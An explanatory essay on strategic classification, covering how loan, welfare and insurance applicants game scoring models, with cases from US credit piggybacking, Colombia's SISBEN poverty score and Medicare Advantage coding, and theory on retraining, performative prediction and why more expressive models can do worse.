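# The risks of complex decision models that ignore gaming by applicants

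## How applicants respond to a model that scores them

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who can react to them. Banks use models to score loan applications, employers to rank CVs, universities to weigh test results, and welfare offices to estimate poverty from household data. Once applicants know or guess what raises their score, some change what they submit to get a better result. The model may then fit them badly, because it was trained on data from people who had not yet reacted to it.

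How applicants respond to a model matters most in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect a person's well-being. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) lists credit, insurance, fraud detection, hiring and university admission as examples. Applicants in these settings also have the most reason to spend money or effort on their scores.

Gaming is well documented in American credit scoring. Even people who would repay their loans routinely do artificial things to look better on paper, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period, according to Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. A more elaborate practice is called "piggybacking". A cardholder can name an authorised user, who may spend on the account without owing the debt, and the account's whole history then appears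 on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined. Around 2007 companies began selling such places on strangers' accounts. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, gives the price as $1,000 to $2,000, with about $200 a month going to the cardholder. The buyer received neither a card nor an account number, and their credit record improved although their income and habits had not changed.

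To find out how much a score could gain, Avery and colleagues took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added to each an old card account with a perfect history, a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance. The average score rose by 6.9 points on the Federal Reserve's 0-to-100 scale. People with two or fewer accounts of their own gained about 19. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, whose scores mark them as the riskiest, moved up a band to near-prime. These gains are close to the maximum, since the researchers chose an unusually good account. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, ran its own simulations and found that added accounts rarely lifted low scorers into the 700s quickly. The two results are compatible because one point on the Federal Reserve scale is worth roughly five FICO points, so the average gain is about 35 FICO points, which can move a borrower up a band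 and still leave them well short of 700.

### What the model learns

A scoring model is built from features, which are recorded facts about each applicant, and labels, which are the outcomes it should learn to predict. For the Federal Reserve study, the credit bureau TransUnion supplied 312 features per person, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of serious missed payments. Federal Reserve staff labelled a borrower "bad" if any account fell 90 or more days behind during an 18-month window, and "good" if at least one account was in order and none was bad or doubtful. They left out unclear cases when fitting the model. An algorithm then added features one at a time, as long as each one improved the separation between good and bad borrowers by a worthwhile margin, and assigned points to each range of a feature's values.

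The model produces a score, which a lender turns into a classifier, a rule that returns yes or no, by approving everyone above a threshold. Milli and colleagues put the usual threshold for prime-rate loans at 58 on a similar 0-to-100 scale.

The lender wants to know whether an applicant could repay the loan, but cannot observe this on the day of the decision. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) calls it the applicant's qualification state. The applicant's features only correlate with that state. Old accounts are associated with repayment because people who have managed credit for years tend to keep managing it. An old account bought last week looks the same in the record, even though the buyer did not spend those years managing it.

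### The basic game

Researchers model the exchange as a game with two moves. The institution, meaning whoever deploys the model and acts on its decisions, goes first and publishes a rule f, which returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant with features x studies the rule and may switch to new features x'. The switch has a manipulation cost, c(x, x'), which stands for whatever the applicant gives up in money, time, knowledge or risk. The applicant chooses the x' that makes

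f(x') − c(x, x')

as large as possible. That choice is the applicant's best response.

Most of the theory's predictions about behaviour follow from this one line. Applicants whom the rule already approves have nothing to gain by changing their features, so they don't. Those whom it would refuse look for the least costly change that would win approval. They make that change if it costs less than 1, the value of approval, and accept refusal if it costs more. No one changes more than is needed to reach the threshold, since going further costs more and brings the same loan.

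*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the cost of manipulation with books. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a pupil's success, so a school might want to use it in admissions. Parents who found out could fill an attic with unread books. For a family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100, the manipulation cost is the price of 50 books. Hardt and colleagues use a scale that differs only in its unit, with refusal as −1 and approval as +1, so an applicant gains 2 from approval and will pay up to 2 to get it.

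The institution's payoff in the game is its accuracy after applicants have responded to the model, which can be well below its accuracy on the training data. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes piggybacking as such a game: the applicant pays to change a feature that predicts repayment, but repayment itself stays the same. To counter piggybacking, FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. It was then warned that this might break Regulation B, a federal rule that requires lenders to consider accounts an applicant shares with a spouse. Credit records do not show which authorised users are spouses, so FICO kept all such accounts in the model and gave them less weight. The loophole came from a protection that the Federal Reserve wrote after women complained that they could not get credit because the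 bureaus held the history of joint accounts in their husbands' names alone.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, developed the two-move set-up for email spam before it was applied to loans and schools. Earlier work had often assumed that the opponent wants to do the filter as much harm as possible. That is too pessimistic, because spammers want profit and don't gain from the filter's errors in themselves. Other work assumed that both sides move at once, which is wrong when spammers can test their messages against the filter before sending them. Brückner and Scheffer therefore let the email provider commit to a filter first and the senders respond to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such leader-and-follower contests in 1934.

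In a 2016 conference paper that gave the field its name, Hardt and colleagues extended the idea to people seeking jobs, schooling or credit. They also looked for learning algorithms that still work when people game them. The change of subject matters because applicants and the institutions that score them can share interests, unlike spammers and mail providers. For example, both benefit when a good student gets into a good college. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), part of the wider study of models that change the data they predict, still starts from Hardt and colleagues' definition of the problem.

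*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that the standard version of the game assumes applicants know the scoring rule exactly, which few borrowers do. Milli and colleagues concede that real people are unlikely to play exact best responses, and describe a slower process in which people learn from each other. Their example is self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a quick search turned up more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score", though much of the advice on them may be wrong. The best response is a benchmark for well-informed applicants, and any real population will also contain people who do more than they need to, guess badly or never try.

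### Gaming, improvement and fraud

Applicants can raise their scores through improvement, which also raises their true quality, or through gaming, which changes the model's inputs but not that quality. The two have very different effects on the institution. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a car insurer whose model uses a car's colour and its number of safety features, both of which correlate with claims. A driver who installs safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the real one, while a driver who picks a different colour lowers only the predicted risk.

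Fraud involves lying, which Hardt and colleagues exclude from gaming. They define gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" and yet give an unintended advantage. The attic full of books meets this definition because the books are real, but an invented salary does not. Couto and colleagues count false information as a form of gaming. They separate an applicant's true income from their declared income and let the applicant either fake, which raises only the declared figure at low cost, or improve, which raises both at high cost. Lies and legal tricks affect a prediction model in much the same way, since both put a misleading number into the same field. But an applicant who lies risks getting caught, and that risk belongs in the manipulation cost.

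People disagree about whether piggybacking, in which a borrower buys a place on a stranger's credit card, is fraud. In Michigan Public's *Good Credit Holders Lend Their Histories for Cash* (2007), an employee of one seller called the business legal, while Ginny Ferguson of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers called it outright fraud, "even if no one else says so". Her members had money at stake, since a broker who helps a borrower commit fraud has to buy the loan back. In March 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against one seller. The settlement bars the company from adding anyone to another person's credit account unless the person added has actual access to it, and from misrepresenting whether piggybacking is legal. It included a judgment of $6,630,678, most of which the agency agreed to suspend because the defendants could not pay, as Consumer Financial Services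 Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020) records. Because the complaint centred on what the company had promised its own customers, the case leaves open whether a borrower who buys a place on a stranger's card deceives the lender. The access condition is still useful because it separates a rented history from the ordinary practice of adding a spouse or grown child to a family card.

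Gaming is harder to tell apart from improvement, because the difference depends on a fact that the institution usually cannot observe. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) treat test preparation as gaming. In their example, courses for the SAT, the American college admissions test, raise scores without really making students readier for college. Yet they also grant that preparation books teach some of the content the exam covers. A course that spends half its hours on algebra and half on how to eliminate wrong answers is presumably part improvement and part gaming. To classify it, the institution would have to know whether students who took the course do better at college than equally able students who did not.

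It is even harder to tell whether paying down a credit card is gaming or improvement. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) describes two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit, each of whom receives a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One puts the whole sum towards the debt, while the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The first now uses a smaller share of the credit limit and gets the higher score, although the two have the same resources and are arguably just as likely to repay a new loan. But the first person will pay less interest from now on, and the second has cash for a bad month. If either difference changes the odds of repayment, the larger payment is partly a real improvement in creditworthiness, or partly a decline, and finding out would require repayment data.

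Much of the basic theory simplifies the problem by assuming that every change applicants make is gaming. Under that assumption, Goodhart's law applies in full, and a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But a lender has much less to fear from applicants trying to raise their scores if the only practical way to do so is to become more likely to repay.

### A running example

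An example with made-up numbers shows which applicants try to change their scores. Suppose a lender's score equals each applicant's true probability of repaying, as long as nobody reacts to it, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more. This cutoff is sensible if applicants don't react, because anyone above it is more likely to repay than not. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant.

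The applicants form two groups of equal size, A and B, with the same spread of repayment probabilities. They differ only in the cost of raising their scores. Moving from x to a higher x' costs 5(x' − x) in group A and 10(x' − x) in group B, the same linear form that Milli and colleagues use for credit scores. Since no applicant accepts a cost above 1, members of group A can raise their scores by at most 0.2 and members of group B by at most 0.1. All of these increases are gaming, because they don't change the probability of repayment.

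| True repayment probability | Cost of reaching 0.5 in group A | Outcome in group A | Cost of reaching 0.5 in group B | Outcome in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | Stays, refused | 2.50 | Stays, refused |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | Moves, approved | 1.50 | Stays, refused |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | Moves, approved | 0.50 | Moves, approved |
| 0.55 | 0 | Already approved | 0 | Already approved |

Group A applicants are approved from 0.3 upward and group B applicants from 0.4. At exactly those points, the cost equals the prize and the applicant is indifferent. Hardt and colleagues assume such a person stays where they are, while Milli and colleagues count them as approved, but with applicants spread evenly the choice doesn't affect the overall results. Between 0.3 and 0.4, only group A applicants are approved. In the table's row for 0.35, two people with the same chance of repaying get different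 results only because one faces higher costs.

Every applicant who raises their score stops at the cutoff of 0.5. In the new applications, the lender will find no one from group A between 0.3 and 0.5, no one from group B between 0.4 and 0.5, and 15 per cent of all applicants exactly at the cutoff. These applicants have the same score, but their true chances of repaying range from 0.3 to just under 0.5.

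The width of these bands depends on the value of approval as much as on the costs. If approval became worth 2 and the costs stayed the same, applicants in group A could move up by 0.4 and be approved starting from 0.1, and those in group B could move up by 0.2 and be approved starting from 0.3.

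## What happens when the institution ignores gaming

The lender in the running example uses a naive model, which ignores how applicants will react to it. Its cutoff of 0.5 gives the right decision for 75% of past borrowers, who had no reason to adjust their records. No rule could do better, because four in ten applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying still default.

Then the lender announces the rule and applicants crowd at the cutoff. To work out the effect on accuracy, it helps to translate the rule back into the scores applicants had before they moved. This gives the effective classifier, which approves group A from 0.3 upward and group B from 0.4. Approving someone with repayment probability x is the right decision with probability x, and refusing them is right with probability 1 − x. Averaged over applicants spread evenly from 0 to 1, a lender whose effective cutoff is t has an accuracy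 of

0.75 − (t − 0.5)².

Accuracy therefore falls to 71% for group A and 74% for group B. Counting the applicants affected gives the same result. In group A, a fifth of applicants get loans by gaming, and only 40% of them repay. Refusing them all would have been right 60% of the time, so the lender loses 20 points of accuracy on a fifth of the group, or four points overall. Group B has half as many gamers and they repay more often, so the loss there is only one point.

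When the model is released, the lender sees only better applications, and it approves 65% of applicants instead of the 50% it expected. It discovers the problem later, when borrowers default. The applicants who gamed the model successfully have spent, on average, half of what the loan is worth to them on changes that don't make them more likely to repay.

### What retraining recovers

The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data. Suppose the lender serves only group A, keeps the score as it is and re-estimates the cutoff. In the new data, applicants at exactly 0.5 repay 40% of the time, while those above 0.5 still repay more often than not. The best cutoff for these data is just above 0.5, so the lender moves it to 0.51. The next applicants learn of the change and cluster at 0.51. Their scores before gaming ranged from 0.31 to 0.51, and they repay 41% of the time. Lending to them still loses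 money, so the lender raises the cutoff again.

| Announced cutoff | Effective cutoff | Repayment rate of the crowd at the cutoff | Accuracy for group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% | 71% |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 45% | 72.75% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% | 75% |

After ten such rounds the cutoff reaches 0.6 and the process stops, because the crowd now repays exactly half the time and refusing it would gain the lender nothing. Retraining has recovered three of the four lost points, but part of that recovery came from making honest applicants worse off. Someone with a 0.55 chance of repaying qualified under the old cutoff without spending anything and must now spend 0.25 to reach the new one.

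A lender that foresaw the reaction would announce a cutoff of 0.7 and get the full 75%, though this would leave applicants worse off, as a later section discusses. The retraining lender cannot discover this from its data. If it tried 0.7, it would find that the applicants clustered at the cutoff repay 60% of the time, which looks like a reason to lend more freely.

### Stable models and best models

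The gap between 0.6 and 0.7 is an example of a more general effect that *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes mathematically. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the data. Gaming is one way this happens. Another is when a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the population of records that appears once that model is in use. A model's loss is its average error. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two targets:

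- The best model, which they call performatively optimal, has the lowest loss when each candidate θ is judged on its own population D(θ).
- A stable model θ* has the lowest loss of all candidates on the one population D(θ*) that it produced itself. Retraining returns the same model, so the cycle ends there.

Their smallest example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With illustrative numbers, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.1θ. Retraining stops changing the model when the two are equal, at θ = 0.222, where both are 72.2%. But the forecaster's average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.25, where the forecast is 75% and the true chance is 72.5%. Slightly overestimating the chance of heads lowers the error because a higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

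In strategic classification, the best model is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the rule that serves the institution best when it moves first and applicants respond. A stable model is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the institution nor the applicants can do better given what the other has done. If an institution says its model has stopped changing after a few rounds of retraining, that is evidence that the model is stable, but not that it is the best one.

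Retraining may also fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. To rule out such cases, they require that the population shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters, that the slope of the loss change at a rate of at most β, and that the loss curve upward at a rate of at least γ, which gives it a single minimum. If ε is less than γ/β, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and the models converge on it quickly. If any one of these three conditions fails, there are cases where retraining never converges. Under a related bound, the stable and best models are close together when ε is small, so an institution whose applicants barely react loses little by just retraining.

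They tested this on a credit dataset of 18,357 people, roughly balanced between those who had defaulted and those who had not. The simulated borrowers could alter three of ten features: their use of existing credit lines, the number of open lines and the number of property loans. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and diverged when they were easy to change. The data were real, but the borrowers' behaviour was a convenient assumption. Every simulated borrower shifted their features in proportion to the model's weights, even those far from any cutoff. In the running example, most applicants change nothing and a few change abruptly, which makes the lender's loss change abruptly too, so the theorem does not apply. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly observes that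 performative prediction assumes smooth responses, while other models start from what applicants want.

Later work has relaxed the conditions for stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a method reaches stability if it updates as data arrive and its average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero. It defines stability for mixtures of models as well as single ones. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists variants of retraining that converge faster, for example by combining the results of several earlier rounds. A stable model can still be worse than the best one, so faster convergence doesn't close the gap between 0.6 and 0.7.

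All of this assumes that the same model always provokes the same response from applicants, which is hard to defend over several years. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point to American colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college that brought the test back would face applicants with different costs than before. Each round of retraining can change the market for gaming, and with it the conditions for the next round.

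### Many institutions, many rounds

Real applicants also face more than one lender, and they learn from each other over time. Couto and colleagues model this with evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average for its group. Lenders choose a medium or a high threshold. Applicants who would repay either leave their application as it is or pay to strengthen it, and applicants who would not repay either fake improvement or actually improve. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, faking costs 1 and improving costs 5. The lender gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default.

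With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, every starting point tested led to the same outcome: all lenders became strict, all good applicants went to the trouble of strengthening applications that were already good enough, and all bad applicants faked theirs and were refused. Every decision was correct, so the lenders succeeded by their own measure. But accuracy does not measure the burden, which shifted entirely to the good applicants.

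In a second outcome, thresholds are medium, good applicants make no extra effort, and bad applicants fake successfully. At the stated payoffs, this outcome can last only if good applicants make up more than 50/60, or about 83%, of the pool.

Faster retraining made that second outcome more likely. In a pool with 85% good applicants and a gain of 20 per repaid loan, 30% of starting points led to it when lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, and 52% did when lenders adapted five times as fast. A plausible reason is that fast-adapting lenders nearly all reach the medium threshold before good applicants have started paying to satisfy strict lenders. After that, lenders who become strict lose too many good customers to benefit, even though some applicants are cheating them. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work with a single decision-maker found that faster updating was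 better for both sides, and they leave the disagreement unresolved.

In another version of the model, strict lenders could tell refused applicants how to qualify. From some starting points, this led to a repeating cycle in which lenders relaxed their standards, bad applicants started faking, lenders tightened their standards, and bad applicants went back to improving.

The outcome also depends on the number of lenders. In a follow-up with finite populations, *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos cut the number of institutions from 100 to 10 in a total of 300 players. Even when medium lenders could spot every fake, lenders were strict and good applicants overspent about 14% of the time, an outcome that had been almost absent with 100 institutions. With few lenders, all of them can turn strict by chance, and applicants then adapt to the strict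 rule.

These models use no field data, and some of their results follow from their assumptions. In the main version, applicants always do better by faking than by improving, because both lead to the same decision and faking is easier. Bad applicants also cannot do nothing, though according to the 2025 paper's appendix, they would be better off doing nothing when every lender is strict. These objections do not undermine the finding that accuracy can recover while applicants are left worse off.

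*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) instead models a population whose makeup changes. Groups for whom the model predicts well grow and the others shrink, so each retraining fits the model to the people who remain. This approach suits a service whose users want accurate predictions better than it suits lending, where an applicant who won't repay benefits from the lender's mistakes.

### Colombia's poverty score

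The best-documented case of people learning to game a cutoff comes from Colombia, which in the 1990s began to ration social programmes, mainly subsidised health insurance, by a poverty score called SISBEN. Interviewers went door to door and asked about housing, utilities, education, family and income. A formula turned the answers into a number from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. The formula was only a weighted average, so model complexity did not cause the gaming that followed.

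*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the urban records for 1994 to 2003, which cover about 18 million people. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed its own data. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years.

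Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the drop at the cutoff. They counted the roughly 16 billion combinations of answers and found no natural break at 47. They also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, and the distribution of scores was smooth each time. Municipalities had not turned to poorer districts over the years either.

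Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so the falsification was mainly in the answers. One municipality claimed to have interviewed about 45,000 people in different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their recorded schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the cutoff, compared with about half the people in the 1993 survey.

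Here, unlike in the basic game, officials did much of the gaming on applicants' behalf. They did it by lying, which Hardt and colleagues would not count as gaming. The score of 31 also goes far beyond what was needed, whereas applicants in the running example stop at the cutoff. Copying a ready-made set of answers takes an official no more effort for a 31 than for a 47. An institution that looks for cheating only among scores at the cutoff would miss cases like this.

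Politicians stood to gain votes. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, and this link appeared only in the six months before an election. Interviews had peaked around elections even before the formula came out, when many people believed an interview was enough to qualify. The published version, *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011), describes a change from strategic timing to corruption.

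Families above the line who got insurance also benefited. By a rough calculation in the 2010 working paper, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost around 7% of the health and social security budget. Officials only lowered scores, so no poor family lost eligibility this way, but the poor were harmed indirectly because the money could have gone to further programmes for them. Camacho and Conover add that some of the manipulation may have done good if the formula had wrongly excluded people in real need. In 2003, nine years after the first interviews, the government replaced the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret.

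### Diagnosis codes in Medicare

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older Americans, lets its members choose a private plan and uses a scoring model to help set what it pays that plan. The people who run the model have known for years that insurers respond to it, and have repeatedly adjusted for that. These private plans, called Medicare Advantage, cover 35.5 million people in 2026, 55% of those eligible, according to the July data book of MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The government pays each plan more for members with higher risk scores, and the score rises with the diagnoses that the plan reports. The insurer is therefore in the applicant's position, and the formula is public.

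MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare Advantage risk scores in 2024 were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. It projects a difference of 10% for 2026. To offset the difference, the law requires the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, to cut all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9%. CMS has never cut them by more. That leaves scores about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion. MedPAC puts total payments at $76 billion, or 14%, above what the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. Most of the excess arises because private plans attract members who cost less than their scores predict.

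The fall from 14% to 10% is a rare real-world measurement of what retraining achieves. Between 2024 and 2026 CMS phased in a new version of the risk model, V28, designed to reduce differences in coding, and MedPAC credits it with taking off 2.9 percentage points in each year. The total excess also fell, from 21% in 2023 to 18%, 17% and 14% over the next three years, according to MedPAC staff figures in Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026). As in the running example, retraining recovered only part of the loss. It is too early to tell whether the remainder will grow again as insurers learn the new model.

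The share of the remainder that comes from gaming is disputed. A plan may report more diagnoses because it invents them, or because it records real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare have no reason to write down. MedPAC counts both and concedes that it often cannot separate them with the available data. The size of the gap is also disputed. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which CMS leaders put it at only 1.5 to 2%. Becker's reported in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* that CMS leaders had released rival estimates early in the year. If their figure describes scores before the 5.9% cut, the cut more than makes up for the extra coding. If it describes scores after the cut, the overpayment is about half of MedPAC's estimate or less, which is still several billion dollars a year.

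The same cut also applies to insurers whose reporting differs widely. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level in 2024, while 16% of members belonged to plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut. Those plans lose money because of what their competitors report. To treat insurers differently, the government would have to know which ones game most, and it cannot tell this from high reporting alone.

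In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) use two hypothetical insurers to show that the one reporting more illness may not be the one exaggerating more. At the first, 5% of members have a condition, and the insurer reports 10%. At the second, whose members are sicker, 12% have it, and the insurer reports about 14%. The first has doubled its true rate, while the second has raised its rate by about a sixth. Chang and colleagues prove that an insurer's willingness to game cannot be calculated from its reports, because nobody outside knows the true rates. They also prove that insurers can still be ranked by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients. This works only if the data capture every relevant difference between patients, and if gaming accounts for all remaining differences in reporting.

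In simulations with 20 agents and strong differences between their patients, auditing the seven worst-ranked agents caught 86% of the five heaviest gamers on average. A standard method that looks for unusual records caught 52%.

The test on real data is much weaker. Private insurers' claims are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used Medicare claims for 37,893 people and ranked US states by how readily their providers diagnosed diabetes. They then compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health system. States with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher for gaming, but the strongest of these correlations was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036. With 104 comparisons, about five would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The study shows that the method can run on real claims, but it provides little evidence about who games Medicare.

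Plans use much of the overpayment for benefits that traditional Medicare lacks, such as lower charges or dental and eye care, and members tell MedPAC that these benefits are their main reason for joining. The extras reached a record level in 2026 despite the new risk model, because plans adjusted their bids. Taxpayers pay for most of the overpayment, and everyone who pays Medicare's standard premium pays for the rest, including people in traditional Medicare, who get none of the extras. MedPAC estimates that the whole $76 billion adds about $175 a year to each person's premium. If coding accounts for its proportional share, about $50 of that comes from diagnosis codes.

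## Why a more complex model can do worse

A lender that loses accuracy to gaming might try to regain it with a more powerful model, which is a reasonable approach in ordinary machine learning. A learning algorithm picks its rule from a model class, the set of all rules it can represent. The wider that set, the greater its expressivity. A linear class can only separate accepted from refused applicants with a straight line or, with more than two features, a flat surface. A neural network, which passes the features through layers of adjustable units, can represent these boundaries and almost any curved one.

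A larger class of decision rules can leave an institution worse off when applicants react to the rule, even if data are unlimited. On a fixed population, a larger class can do harm when data are scarce, because it may fit accidents of the sample, but this risk disappears with unlimited data. The best rule in the larger class is then at least as good as the best in the smaller one, because the larger class contains every rule in the smaller. When applicants react, the population changes with the rule, so this reasoning no longer applies.

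### When fewer options help

*Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) proves that a more complex model can do worse in a broad family of games. In these games, a learner chooses a model, and a second player, the environment, stands for everyone who reacts to it. Each tries to minimise its own loss, and play settles at a Nash equilibrium. If some other pair of choices would lower the learner's loss without raising the environment's, there is always a way to remove models from the learner's class so that the game has a new equilibrium with a lower loss for the learner.

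The theorem assumes that the game is strongly monotone, a condition that ensures it has only one equilibrium. It also assumes that both losses are smooth, and convex (bowl-shaped) in the two players' choices taken together. The learner's equilibrium model must lie inside its class rather than on the edge, and a small change to that model must change how the environment responds.

At the equilibrium, a small change to the learner's model would not reduce its loss if the environment stayed fixed. But the environment reacts, and because of that reaction, a small enough step in the right direction does reduce the loss. For a step of size δ, the reduction is proportional to δ, while any offsetting increase is at most proportional to δ². If the learner could still choose any model, it would then move back, because doing so would lower its loss on the new data. Handina and Mazumdar therefore remove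 the models it would move back to.

The lender in the running example shows a similar mechanism, although its applicants move too abruptly for the theorem to apply. When it served only group A and could choose any cutoff, retraining moved the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6, where it stayed, with 74% accuracy. Suppose the lender's software allowed only cutoffs of 0.7 or more. The lender would start at 0.7, the permitted value closest to 0.5. Applicants with a true repayment chance of 0.5 or more would get loans, retraining would leave the cutoff there, and accuracy would be 75%.

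This example also shows that a smaller class of models is not necessarily simpler. A cutoff of 0.7 is no easier to explain or compute than a cutoff of 0.6. The proof removes a specific set of models, and choosing that set requires knowing the environment's loss, including what gaming costs. Handina and Mazumdar describe the theorem as an existence proof, so it does not imply that a bank would gain by replacing a neural network with a short scorecard. A neural network's loss would also rarely meet the theorem's convexity condition.

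One proposed way to choose among candidate model classes is to try each one, let the decision maker and applicants adjust until both settle, and drop the classes that do clearly worse. In theory, this works quickly if both sides adjust in small steps on a known schedule. But a lender would have to wait to see which borrowers default before it could score each trial.

Handina and Mazumdar compare their result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city builds an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Everyone takes it, so each narrow road carries 4,000 cars and the trip takes 40 + 40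 = 80 minutes. A driver who switched back alone would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does. The drivers would be better off without the shortcut, just as the learner can be better off without some of its models.

### People who object to a model's data

In a more concrete example, people dislike some of the features a model uses. They answer truthfully if its predictions depend only on features they accept. Otherwise, a share s of them submits random data.

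Suppose a yes-or-no model makes 10% errors with all the features and 20% with only the accepted ones. On random data any model is wrong half the time. The full model's error is therefore

0.1(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.1 + 0.4s,

which exceeds 20% once s is above 25%. (The general proof guarantees an advantage for the simple model only from 40% in this case, because it ignores the mistakes the full model makes on honest data.)

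If the institution promises to ignore the disputed features but keeps them on file, people who think ahead have little reason to trust the promise. Once everyone answered truthfully, the institution could halve its error by using those features. Deleting the data would make the promise credible.

The protesters in this example want to change what the institution does, whereas a loan applicant wants the loan and would probably lose it by submitting random answers. Such protest is easier to imagine where a wrong prediction does the person little harm, as with product ratings or surveys, though even there a quarter of the population is a large share to protest.

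### Committing first removes the paradox

An institution that commits to a rule first and correctly predicts how applicants will respond never does worse with a larger class of rules, as Handina and Mazumdar prove in an appendix (Proposition A.1). It can still announce the rule that was best in the smaller class. Applicants will respond to that rule in the same way, so the institution can always do at least as well as before.

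The paper calls the proof trivial, but the proposition greatly limits when a more complex model can do worse. In the standard setup of strategic classification, the institution moves first and fully knows applicants' costs, so this cannot happen. It can still happen to institutions that ignore gaming, that only retrain after applicants have adapted, or that make commitments applicants don't believe.

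The proposition concerns the best rule in the class, which training may not find. To foresee how applicants will react, the institution must also work out each applicant's best response. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) points out that this problem is generally intractable for non-linear models, and uses an approximation instead. The proposition's guarantee does not cover an institution that predicts these responses badly.

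The guarantee also fails when applicants move first. In another of Handina and Mazumdar's examples, applicants jointly commit to shifting their features by a fixed amount, and the institution fits its model to the shifted data. The true outcome is a linear function of two features. Against a linear model, applicants do best with a shift of 1, and the average squared error is 0.5, in units set by the strength of the true relationship. The larger model adds a bump-shaped term that peaks where both features are zero. Against this model, applicants shift by about 3.4, and the error rises to about 0.78. The larger model fits at least as well for any given shift, but its error is higher here because applicants shift further.

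Whether a larger model does worse depends largely on which term the institution adds. The linear model in this example has no constant. Adding the bump makes the problem worse, but if the institution added a constant instead, it could subtract the shift exactly and predict without error. The number of terms in a model is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform.

Whether an institution really moves first depends on timing as well as on announcements. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that either side can lead, depending on how often each one updates. A lender that refits its model every week, while applicants take years to change their habits, is in effect following them. In the linear and logistic regressions the paper studied, both sides could have lower losses when applicants led.

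### Better predictors, worse service

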